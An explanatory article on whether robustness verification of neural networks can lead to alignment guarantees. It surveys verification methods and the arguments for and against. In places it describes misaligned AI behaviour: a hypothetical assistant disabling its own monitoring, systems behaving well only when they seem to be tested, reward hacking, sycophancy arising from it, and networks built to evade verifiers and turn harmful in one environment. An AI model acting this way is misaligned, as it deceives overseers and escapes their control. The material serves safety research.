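# Whether robustness verification research is a stepping stone toward alignment guarantees

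## What robustness verification proves and what alignment would need

Robustness verification is a branch of computer science that produces mathematical proofs about neural networks. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Its numerical settings, called weights, are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. The proofs usually show only that small changes to one particular input, such as a photograph, cannot change the network's output in an unacceptable way. AI alignment is the separate, larger problem of making AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Some researchers hope for similar mathematical guarantees of alignment, and whether the existing proofs are a step toward them depends first on what those proofs establish.

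### Adversarial examples and local robustness

The field grew out of a discovery about image classifiers, which are networks that assign a label such as "panda" to a picture. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used a standard optimisation procedure to search for very small changes to correctly classified images that would alter their labels. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard for a person to tell from the originals. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Many also caused errors in networks with a different design or different training data, so the problem was not limited to one badly trained model.

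*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple account of the cause. A single unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and the average size of a weight is m. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, all the shifts push the sum the same way, and it moves by ε × m × n. With ε at 0.01, an average weight of 0.1 and 10,000 pixels, the sum moves by 10, although no single pixel has changed visibly. Theorists were still studying the phenomenon in 2026, when *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* reached the conclusion stated in its title.

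The obvious remedy is to attack the network during training and teach it the right answers on the altered inputs. This helps, but a better attack might still succeed. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a strong attack on a picture of a handwritten eight that failed to change the network's answer, despite taking 200 search steps from each of 10 random starting points. Exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network answer "two". Many published defences have failed once someone devised a stronger attack, which is the main reason researchers turned to proof.

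The property they set out to prove is local robustness. Fix an input x and a distance ε. A network is locally robust at x if, for every x' whose distance from x is at most ε, the network gives x' the same label as x. In symbols:

for all x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, label(x') = label(x).

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early solver for such questions, states the property in this form and measures distance by the largest change to any one coordinate, so the permitted inputs form a box around x. Other work uses ordinary straight-line distance, which gives a ball. Both sets contain far too many points to test one at a time, so showing that the property holds for every point requires a proof.

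Local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one input, so a second photograph needs a second proof. It also doesn't require the label to be right, so a network that calls a cat a dog throughout the neighbourhood of a picture is locally robust there. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) requires the true label throughout the neighbourhood, which works wherever someone knows the true label. Global robustness is a stronger property that requires stable outputs around all inputs. Katz and colleagues expressed it by comparing two copies of the same network on neighbouring inputs, but they could prove it only for small networks.

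### Specifications, certificates and verifiers

Local robustness is one example of a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. Most specifications for neural networks have two parts, a precondition that marks out a set of inputs and a postcondition that every resulting output must meet. For local robustness, the precondition is the box around x and the postcondition is the label. Other specifications draw on knowledge of the task. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) cites one for a collision-avoidance network, which must not advise an aircraft "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Engineers can write this rule as ranges for five measurements and a condition on five output scores.

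A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification. If it succeeds, it produces a certificate, which is a proof or data that lets someone else check a proof. A single input that violates the specification is enough to show that the network doesn't meet it. A verifier may also stop without an answer.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it certifies every true property it can express. Neither quality is much use alone. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but would certify nothing. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that a program that declared a network robust whenever an attack failed would be complete, since no attack can find an adversarial example that does not exist. But it would also certify networks whose flaws the attack had missed.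 Soundness matters more for safety, because the false assurance an unsound verifier gives is worse than the effort an incomplete one wastes.

The 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues already contained a sound but very incomplete method. For each layer of a network, they computed a limit on how much the layer could magnify a change to its input. Multiplying these limits gives a bound for the whole network. If the product is small, no small change to the input can have a large effect on the output, but a large product is inconclusive. For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier at the time, the limits for the eight layers with weights multiply to roughly 790,000, which is a valid bound on those layers but far too loose to certify anything of interest. Much of the later research has tried to tighten such bounds without making them impractical to compute.

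### A worked example

A network small enough to check by hand shows where the looseness comes from. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units of the most common type, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. The units compute

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2),

and the network then computes a margin, h1 − h2 + 0.3. It gives the label A if the margin is positive and B otherwise. At the input (1, 0) both hidden units equal 1, the margin is 0.3 and the label is A. Suppose each coordinate is free to move by 0.1. Does the label stay A?

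The cheapest method carries a range of possible values through the network one step at a time.

- x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1.
- x1 − x2 therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does x1 + x2. Both are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing.
- The margin is at least 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1 and at most 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7.

The proof fails because the lower bound is negative, but the negative bound comes from the interval method, not from a flaw in the network. A margin of −0.1 would require h1 = 0.8, which needs x1 = 0.9, and h2 = 1.2, which needs x1 = 1.1. No input can have both values of x1, but the interval method does not account for the two units sharing their inputs.

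A better method keeps each unit as a formula in x1 and x2 for as long as it can. Both ReLUs are certain to be in their pass-through state here, so the margin is exactly

(x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2) + 0.3 = 0.3 − 2·x2.

The first input cancels. Since x2 is at most 0.1, the margin is at least 0.1, and the property holds. The formula and the fact that both sums stay positive form a certificate that a reader can check in a few seconds.

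For any ε up to 0.5, beyond which the ReLUs may switch off, the same calculation gives an interval bound of 0.3 − 4ε and a true minimum of 0.3 − 2ε.

| ε | Lower bound from intervals | True minimum of the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | true, and intervals prove it |
| 0.075 | 0 | 0.15 | true, but intervals just fail |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | true, but intervals fail |
| 0.15 | −0.30 | 0 | false: the label changes at x2 = 0.15 |

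Interval bounds certify the network only for ε below 0.075, although the property holds for every ε below 0.15. The method needs less computation, but it misses half the real safety margin even in a network with a single hidden layer of two units. In a deep network, the imprecision accumulates from layer to layer.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example, a toy steering network whose output must stay below 20. Plain intervals give a range of 0 to 22, which is too wide to prove that it does. Tracking the formulas narrows the range to between 6 and 16, which proves the output stays within the limit.

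### The main families of method

Exact search treats verification as a constraint problem. The user writes the network, the permitted inputs and the opposite of the desired property as one set of equations and inequalities, and a general-purpose solver looks for values that satisfy them all. If no such values exist, the property holds. If some do, they form a counterexample. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical case analysis with arithmetic. Mixed-integer solvers work similarly, using some variables that must be whole numbers. Each ReLU whose state is uncertain gets a variable that is 1 when the unit passes its input through and 0 when it outputs zero. These methods are sound and complete in theory, but a network with n uncertain ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of settings to check. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so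 no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Good solvers skip most of the combinations in practice, but *Veriphi* (2026) still describes exact methods as scaling poorly.

Bound propagation gives up completeness for speed. It computes, layer by layer, limits on the values a network can take over a whole set of inputs. The interval calculation above is its simplest form, and according to Gowal and colleagues it takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. More refined versions carry linear formulas through the layers, as in the second half of the example. When a ReLU is on for some permitted inputs and off for others, no single linear formula describes its output, so the verifier encloses the output between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, for instance, the upper line rises from 0 to 1. At an input of 0, that line allows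 an output of 0.5, although the real output is 0. The bound remains sound, but each such unit makes it somewhat looser.

Branch-and-bound combines the two approaches. When a fast bound fails to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem into smaller pieces and bounds each one separately. In the example, plain intervals gave a lower limit of −0.1 at ε = 0.1. Cutting the range of x1 in half raises the limit on each half to 0, which is still not enough, and cutting it into quarters raises the limit to 0.05, which completes the proof without any formulas. Splitting x2 would not have raised the limit, so the choice of where to cut matters. A verifier can also split on the state of a ReLU, on in one piece and off in the other, so that the unit is linear in each. Once it has split every uncertain unit, the answer is exact. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way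 to feed the information from these splits back into fast bound propagation, so that the work runs on graphics processors. The method also gives a sound bound if the user stops it early, and the tool that won that year's international verification competition used it.

Randomized smoothing changes the object of the proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier and build a new one around it. To label an image, the new classifier adds random noise many times over, runs the original on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If the winning label has probability at least pA under the noise and every other label at most pB, then the new classifier's label cannot change within a straight-line distance of

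R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is about 1.16. For scale, a distance of 1.0 allows someone to change ten pixels by 80 brightness steps out of 255, or a thousand pixels by 8.

The theorem assumes nothing about the original network, so the network can be any size. However, the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it. Nobody can compute pA and pB exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them by sampling, and each certificate therefore holds with a chosen high probability rather than with certainty.

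The last family of methods, training for certifiability, prepares the network before verification. The training loss includes both the ordinary error and the worst case allowed by the bounds. Gowal and colleagues did this with plain intervals, starting with ε at zero and raising it slowly while shifting weight from fitting the data toward meeting the specification. The networks adapted until the crude interval bounds became tight.

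The worked example suggests how this can happen. If the two hidden units are replaced with one, ReLU(1 − 2·x2), and the margin is that unit minus 0.7, the network still computes 0.3 − 2·x2 near (1, 0), but intervals now certify it all the way to 0.15. Two networks with the same behaviour can differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes more recent methods that mix the interval term with an attack-based one in adjustable proportions. Training for verification can also limit what a network can express. Cohen and colleagues observed in 2019 that exact methods could handle even moderately large networks only if the training had restricted them in this way.

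### What an alignment guarantee would have to cover

An alignment guarantee would be a proof or sound bound showing that an AI system will not act against its overseers' intentions in ways that matter, including in new situations. The bound could be on a probability, since few engineers expect certainty from any complex machine. There is no agreed way to turn this definition into a specification, partly because intentions are hard to state exactly. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind article by people who built several of the methods above, acknowledges that specifications of correct behaviour "are often difficult to precisely state". It describes small image perturbations as a testbed for developing techniques and lists learning specifications from human feedback as future work.

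Defining the inputs that a proof must cover is a separate difficulty. A local robustness proof covers a small region of inputs that the verifier's user chose in advance. An AI assistant receives questions, documents and web pages in any combination, and a small region around one request contains only near-copies of that request. Cordeiro and colleagues note the same obstacle for much simpler networks. A statement of correctness should cover the inputs that the network will receive in operation, but in most cases those inputs have no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a set of small regions around the training examples, which leaves out inputs unlike those examples.

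An alignment guarantee would also have to cover the consequences of the network's outputs in the world. Katz and colleagues proved facts about the advice that a collision-avoidance network gives, but left for future work whether aircraft that follow the advice avoid collisions. Answering that question requires a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings. Engineers know the relevant physics well for aircraft, but nobody has written such a description for a system that writes software or negotiates with people.

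Finally, the guarantee would have to hold in use as well as under test. Szász and colleagues show that this can fail even for local robustness. Verifiers analyse an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds its results, so the order of operations can change the output. In double-precision arithmetic with default rounding, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 when computed from left to right and 1 when the subtraction is done first. Different hardware adds numbers in different orders. The researchers built networks that detect these differences and switch to harmful behaviour only in a chosen environment, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

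An attacker has to plant that kind of flaw on purpose. The concern in alignment also includes systems that come out of ordinary training with a tendency to behave well when the situation looks like a test. A proof over a set of inputs covers every cue within that set that might reveal whether a test is under way, which no finite amount of testing can do. It does not cover cues outside the set, or differences between the network as modeled in the proof and the one that runs.

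Researchers disagree about what this gap between the two kinds of guarantee implies. Some think robustness verification is developing the methods that will lead to alignment guarantees. Others think it won't lead to them, because alignment requires a different kind of property. A third group would seek guarantees by checking an AI system's outputs before they take effect, instead of verifying the network itself.

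## The case that it is a stepping stone

Researchers see robustness verification as a step toward alignment guarantees for several reasons. Some expect its methods to carry over to harder properties. Others think a safety property could become provable if developers trained systems with the proof in mind. A third group wants the AI systems that oversee other AI systems to be harder to fool, and a fourth regards mathematical proof as the proper basis for trusting any critical software. These positions are largely independent, so someone who doubts that an alignment guarantee is achievable may still want robust overseers.

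### A testbed for general methods

Kohli and colleagues in DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group set out this position in March 2019. They defined a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification. By that definition, a misled image classifier and a controller that breaks a safety limit have the same kind of fault. The group used small image perturbations as a testbed, but its plans went well beyond them. It wanted to learn specifications from human feedback. It also wanted AI to help design tests and verifiers, since designing them by hand would get harder as systems grew. Its other goals were specifications that matter directly in the real world and public tools for other engineers.

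In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, Kohli, who led the group, explained why the methods might generalise. An ordinary test checks a network on one input at a time, while bound propagation in effect checks infinitely many at once, much as six equations for the walls, floor and ceiling enclose every point in a room.

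That procedure isn't specific to robustness. Suppose a verifier has shown that, for every permitted input, a network's first output lies between 0.2 and 0.5 and its second between 0.1 and 0.3. It follows, without further analysis of the network, that neither output is negative, that their sum is at most 0.8 and that the sum of their squares is at most 0.34. The bounds don't show that the first output is always larger than the second, because 0.2 is less than 0.3. Proving that would require tighter bounds, but not a different kind of method.

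Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, turned this observation into a general method. They wrote a specification as a function F of the network's input x and output y, and required that

F(x, y) ≤ 0 for every x in the permitted set.

For local robustness, F is the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one, which is a linear function of the outputs. The DeepMind researchers extended verification to nonlinear functions and tried it on three examples.

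- **Physics.** A network that predicts the motion of a damped pendulum should never predict that the pendulum gains energy. The energy is mgh + ½ml²ω², where m is the mass, g the strength of gravity, h the height, l the length and ω the speed of rotation. The specification says that the energy of the predicted state is no greater than the energy of the current one.
- **A later calculation.** An accounting system reads handwritten digits and adds them up. The specification limits the expected error in the total, whatever happens to the individual digits.
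- **The meaning of labels.** Confusing a hamster with a mouse is a smaller mistake than confusing it with a lorry. The specification gives every wrong label a distance from the true one and limits the expected distance.

The last example shows how the method deals with curved functions. Let d_j be the distance of label j from the true label, P_j the probability that the network gives it, and t the largest acceptable average distance. The requirement is that the sum of P_j × d_j is at most t. A classifier computes each P_j by taking the exponential of the label's score y_j and dividing by the total for all labels. Multiplying through by that total turns the requirement into

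Σ exp(y_j) × (d_j − t) ≤ 0.

The exponential is a curve, and exact optimisation over curves is hard. The verifier therefore uses its bounds on each score to enclose the curve from above with a straight line joining the curve's values at those bounds. If a score lies between 0 and 1, the line rises from 1 to 2.72. At a score of 0.5, the line gives 1.86, while the true value is 1.65. The overestimate makes the bound looser but keeps it sound, just as the straight lines around an uncertain ReLU do. The verifier then finds the largest value F could take within the enclosure, which is a convex optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. If that value is below zero, the property holds for every permitted input.

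The field's shared tools have also become more general. Many verifiers accept queries in a common language, VNN-LIB, whose first version assumed a single network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that allows several networks, repeated uses of the same network and conditions on its hidden layers. A user can ask whether an old and a new model agree across a set of inputs, or put a limit on a value inside a network as well as on its output. The new version also records which number format the user expects the solver to use. The first version left this ambiguous, which could make a proof unsound.

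A more expressive language doesn't make the questions easier to answer, however. Bounds loosen as the permitted set grows, as they did in the two-unit network worked through earlier. Qin and colleagues' examples stay close to the testbed, since two of them still concern small changes to images and the pendulum network takes only three numbers as input. The testbed argument fails if the methods work only because the regions are small or the networks simple, or if the properties that matter for alignment cannot be written as constraints on inputs and outputs.

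Kohli described the fundamental issues in near-term and long-term AI safety as "quite similar", and said his group shared techniques with DeepMind's separate team for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could in principle solve any problem. A system with a narrow job needs only a narrow language for its specification, but Kohli conceded that the language for instructing an AGI was "a unique challenge".

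### An easy property with room to spare

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a different reason for hope in February 2018. He worried that a powerful AI system might do irreversible damage in a single failure, so good average performance would not be enough. He considered the difficulty of controlling worst-case behaviour one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with current machine-learning techniques might prove impossible. He responded by asking for less than perfect behaviour.

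Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which a system performs badly because it meets a situation it cannot handle, from malign failures, in which it stays competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended. A system that fails benignly may act erratically or let an attacker exploit it, as flawed software ordinarily does. For example, a coding assistant fails benignly if it produces a broken program on an unusual request, and malignly if it recognises an unusual opportunity to disable its own monitoring and takes it.

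He limited the goal to preventing malign failures. Benign failures can be disastrous when the stakes are high, but he thought that eliminating them in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible. Malign failures systematically favour the system's unintended goals, so they are dangerous even without an attacker or some other hazardous technology. He also thought they were less likely than benign failures and might be avoidable.

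Christiano's goal sets a weaker requirement on each input than local robustness does, although the requirement has to hold over a far larger set of inputs. Local robustness treats every change of label as a violation, even a harmless one. Under Christiano's goal, a system could give wrong or useless answers as long as it did not competently work against its overseers.

The line between the two kinds of failure is not always clear. Christiano's own example was a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that scores best. A small error in the predictions is only incompetence, but the search will find and exploit it, producing a capable system that pursues the wrong thing. He hoped the line would be sharper for corrigible systems, which let people correct them, but called this hope highly speculative.

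Christiano named two obstacles to verification, the complexity of useful models and the lack of a specification. He thought the complexity might be manageable as long as developers are free to train the model to be easy to verify, and the property is an "easy" one that the model satisfies with room to spare.

Loose bounds are a problem when the true margin is close to zero, but much less of one when there is more slack. In the two-unit network, the margin was h1 − h2 + 0.3, and with ε at 0.1 the interval method failed because its lower bound was −0.1. If the constant were 1.3 instead, the lower bound would be 0.9 and the proof would succeed, although the method would be just as imprecise. The proof would also succeed for every other ε below 0.325.

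Christiano also described the idea as an adversary looking for an input that causes a failure. A complete list of inputs, each with a check that the system behaves well on it, would prove that the adversary must fail, but the list would be exponentially long. A proof system can produce a shorter proof by giving the adversary more power than it really has. Interval bounds do this when they let the two hidden units receive different values of x1. A network that withstands the stronger adversary also withstands the real one, and the certificate can be short. A network with slack is more likely to withstand the stronger adversary.

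The argument depends on catastrophe being easy to avoid. Christiano reasoned that a system can stay very far from anything irreversible, and decline to act in doubtful cases, without losing much usefulness. Many models would have this property, so developers could search among them for one that also does its job well. He suggested several ways to obtain the specification, including a slow but trusted model of the overseer.

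Another researcher objected, in a discussion with Christiano, that avoiding catastrophe may not be separate from the rest of the task. If people use an AI system for something as large as helping to prevent a nuclear war, its success and its avoidance of disaster depend on the same reasoning. Many small decisions could also go wrong together because they rely on the same mistaken model of the world. In that case, satisfying the safety property is as hard as doing the task.

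Some people who work on formal proof also object that it takes too much computation. The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* discusses an attempt to prove facts about small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The computation required for the proofs grew almost as fast as the cube of the model's width, so doubling the width multiplied it by nearly eight. The essay concludes that applying formal methods directly to the learned network is "a nonstarter". Christiano's argument assumes that training can reduce the computation required, and results on one small problem don't rule that out.

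Training for verification may also make models less capable. The research nonprofit FAR.AI compared image classifiers in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). DensePure, the leading certified method of 2022, correctly labelled 84% of unaltered photographs from the standard ImageNet collection. The best classifier without certificates reached 91.0%, and an uncertified one had reached 84% in 2018. ImageNet is a demanding test, though, because the right label often wins by a small margin. Christiano's argument implies that models would lose less capability if the property to be verified were easy to satisfy. The argument would be wrong if models trained to keep well clear of catastrophe lost the abilities that made them useful, or if the bounds remained inconclusive even for those models.

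### Overseers that a trained system can exploit

FAR.AI compared classifiers as part of an argument that robustness matters for alignment today, even if no one ever proves a guarantee for a whole system. Most plans for aligning a main AI system use other networks as helpers, most commonly a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a system's responses, the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the main system toward responses that the reward model scores highly. If some bad responses also score highly, training will tend to find them, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

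FAR.AI gave its own rough estimates of the danger for different uses of a helper. Scalable oversight gives human judges AI assistance, for example by having two systems debate a question. In imitation learning, the system copies examples of human behaviour. Amplification lets a system trained by imitation consult copies of itself, then uses further training to condense the combined system into a new model.

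| Use of the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | medium | high | high |
| Scalable oversight | medium | high | high |
| Imitation learning | medium | low | low to medium |
| Amplification based on imitation | high | low | medium |
| Auditing tools | low | medium | low to medium |

The incentive is greatest when training maximises the helper's score. An auditing tool doesn't give the main system this signal, but developers reintroduce some of the pressure if they keep adjusting a model that fails the audit until it passes.

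The argument also depends on more capable networks not becoming robust on their own. FAR.AI's main evidence was KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. FAR.AI researchers trained an attacking program with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. A later attacker won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, although KataGo is strongly superhuman at about 2,000. FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. By "solved" it meant only that nobody could in practice exploit systems to cause a catastrophe.

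Research from 2026 supports the claim that reward models remain exploitable. *HARVE* (2026) introduced a test of 1,203 matched pairs, each with a good response and one that games the scoring, covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. The eight reward models tested failed severely on particular kinds of pair. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model to search for weaknesses in a fixed reward model. After learning to game coding tasks, it also became more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter or agree with users, although nothing had rewarded it for that.

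More robust reward models also appear to produce better systems. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, trained with RLHF using either an ordinary reward model or one hardened by adversarial training. A separate language model, acting as judge, preferred the copies trained with hardened reward models, and those copies drifted less from the original. This is encouraging, but the judge is also a neural network that might share some of the same weaknesses, and its preferences don't directly measure what people would prefer.

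But adversarial training doesn't prove anything about the reward model, and neither do the remedies in the other two studies. *HARVE* edits the reward model's final scoring step to make it less sensitive to signs of hacking, and Beigi and colleagues train a detector. The closest use of a certificate is in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori, 2026). During RLHF, each response has an advantage, which is roughly how much better it scores than the system's typical response. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If an error in the reward model flips the sign from negative to positive, training reinforces a response that it should discourage.

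One method computes how far the reward model's weights would have to move to flip the sign. This distance is a certified radius like the one in randomized smoothing, but for changes to the weights instead of the input. Responses with a small radius then count for less in training. The method reduced reward hacking and beat the alternatives in most comparisons on two standard benchmarks. It does not establish that the reward model is right, since a confident mistake can have a large radius.

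That limitation applies to the component argument in general. A reward model that consistently gives nonsense a high score is still locally robust, and training can move a system's responses far from any neighbourhood that a verifier has checked. Theoretical work also supports this concern. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as occurring when a model of the environment ranks one way of behaving above another but the true environment reverses the ranking. It proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the system can choose from a large range of behaviours, and that the same holds for reward hacking. It also finds a weaker condition achievable over a limited planning horizon, which suggests that bounding the damage is a more realistic aim than preventing every error.

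FAR.AI itself was more enthusiastic about "fault tolerant" alignment methods, which would work even when the helpers are vulnerable. It noted that adversarial robustness had received a lot of attention but made only modest progress. If these alignment methods succeed, robust helpers will be useful but not essential. If proofs about small neighbourhoods do not reduce exploitation in practice, the argument will support research on robustness but not on verification.

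### Proof as the foundation of safe AI

The broadest argument starts from formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. Engineers routinely use them to design chips and find flaws in software. *Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI*, a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that AI needs the same discipline. Benchmarks and searches for bugs show how a model behaves on the cases someone tried, but they don't give developers a clear account of when or why it fails. The paper proposes using formal methods to prove that a trained model has a safety property, steer training toward that property, and produce reliable explanations of what the model computes.

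Sanjit Seshia and co-authors have developed a more detailed version since 2016, called "verified AI". They start from three things any verification needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. Their main example is an automatic emergency brake, in which a neural network detects objects in camera images and a controller applies the brakes. It may be impossible to define mathematically what counts as a pedestrian in an image, but engineers can specify that the car must keep a minimum distance from other objects, then work backward to what the network must do for that to hold.

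On this view, robustness verification supplies one part of a larger proof, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a car needs 30 metres to stop and must end up at least 2 metres from an obstacle. If the network's estimate of the distance is never wrong by more than 1.5 metres, a controller that brakes at an estimated 33.5 metres is safe, since the true distance is then at least 32 metres. The bound on the network's error is an input-output property of the kind verifiers already handle. Combined with a model of the brakes and the road, it supports a conclusion about what happens in the world. Seshia and co-authors say explicitly that better tools for verifying networks are "not enough" without progress on the other parts.

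*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, describes a similar division of labour between experiment and proof. For example, experiments might establish that one force is below 100 newtons and another is below 200, and a proof can then establish that their sum is below 300. The survey describes scalable verification of deep networks as potentially very valuable for this reason, but says the criteria for safety at the scale of a society will probably come from other fields of research.

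These ideas have attracted funding from people concerned with advanced AI. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes a programme on safe learning-enabled systems that the US National Science Foundation launched with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two philanthropic funders. ARIA, a British government research agency, cited as one reason for its own programme that formal methods had been extended to networks with more than 100 million parameters.

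Supporters now claim that the approach extends to the most advanced systems. In the keynote abstract *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, Singh (2026) rejects the common view that formal methods are too rigid or too slow for language models and agents. He describes frameworks that certify secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic responses in conversation, and others that build agents that provably obey formal constraints. He says the certificates generalise better than the results of benchmarks or red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. How much assurance such a certificate provides depends on which conversations it covers and whether it gives certainty or a probability.

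One weakness of the comparison with computer chips is that a chip's designers know what each part is for and can describe the signals it will receive, whereas a trained network has no such plan and may operate in surroundings that nobody understands well. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* discusses a proposal to require formal proof that synthetic DNA is safe for humans. Biologists do not yet know what all human DNA does, and the speaker compares the demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software, where people understand the domain well enough to state what the program should do.

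Seshia and co-authors accept that some environments are impossible to describe in advance, and propose monitoring a system's assumptions while it runs and switching to a safe fallback when those assumptions fail. The claim that proof is the foundation of safe AI would be hard to defend if the assumptions routinely failed without the monitors detecting it, or if certified systems performed no better in use than systems that had only passed thorough tests.

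## The case that it is a dead end

Critics of the stepping-stone view argue that alignment needs different kinds of properties from those verifiers prove, so better verifiers would bring it no closer. They mostly accept that verifiers prove what their designers claim, but they argue that nobody can specify what an aligned system must do, and that a proof about a network's outputs does not establish how those outputs affect people. Some requirements also concern a system's beliefs or intentions rather than its outputs. Some critics add that large networks have too many weights to reason about, but the first objection would apply even if verification required no computation.

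### The missing specification

In a 2019 reply to Christiano's 2018 proposals for controlling worst-case behaviour, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that a verifier needs a specification. A central difficulty of AI safety is that nobody can write a good specification of what people want. Shah thought this looked like a "deal-breaker" unless researchers combined verification with other methods. Christiano had already conceded much of the point, saying that the lack of a specification seemed at first sight impossible to fix.

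Ordinary software offers a precedent. Tony Hoare, a pioneer of program verification, wrote in 1995 that he and his colleagues had expected programmers to embrace formal methods once programs became large and safety-critical. Programs did become large and critical, and many failed, but Hoare found that the causes were nearly always poor analysis of requirements or poor management. A proof that a program does what its designers asked doesn't help if they asked for the wrong thing.

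The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* distinguishes two gaps, one between the specification and the program and the other between the specification and the world. A proof closes only the first. Suppose a specification limits a medical pump to 10 millilitres an hour, but the safe limit for a small child is 5. A pump that provably meets the specification can still give the child an overdose.

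In 2021 Quinn Dougherty, who had experience with software for writing formal proofs, distinguished three ways the search for a specification of safe AI might end.

- Safety is formally specifiable if someone eventually writes down what a safe AI system is, and someone turns that description into a form a computer can check.
- It is informally specifiable if a description exists in mathematics or philosophy but nobody produces a computable version, either because there is none or because it would take far too much work.
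- It is nonspecifiable if nobody ever writes the description down.

Formal verification applies only if safety can be formally specified. Dougherty estimated a probability of two thirds to three quarters that specialists in verification tools had no useful way to prevent an AI catastrophe.

Dougherty's main test case was the work of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who proposes "provably beneficial" machines. Such a machine would aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Russell has sketched a theorem he would like to prove, which is that under suitable conditions the machine's behaviour would very probably be close in value to the best that any machine with the same resources could achieve. Dougherty found the principles far from mathematically precise and saw nothing in them yet for a verification expert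 to work on. The theorem would need a measure of value, and someone would have to decide how close and how probable is enough.

Dougherty suspected that the boundary between the first two cases depends partly on tools, so a property that can only be specified informally today might become checkable later. Dougherty also asked supporters of formal methods to describe a catastrophe whose occurrence would depend on whether a program met a particular specification. Many people who doubt that safety can be specified instead expect harm to accumulate from the average behaviour of many slightly misaligned systems. Lowering each system's error rate might not prevent that.

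Even supporters of mathematical guarantees accept that specification is hard. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, warn that a measurable substitute for harm may track people's judgement well in normal conditions but fail once a system optimises for it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. For example, if the substitute for safe medical advice were "the answer tells the reader to consult a doctor", a system could satisfy it by adding one sentence to any answer. Systems that are better at planning need more accurate specifications.

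Developers could try to learn the specification from data instead, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data, even in unlimited supply, fit more than one account of what people want. A person who always picks tea over coffee might slightly prefer tea or be unable to drink coffee. Both explanations fit every observed choice, but when the tea runs out, an assistant should offer coffee only if the first is true.

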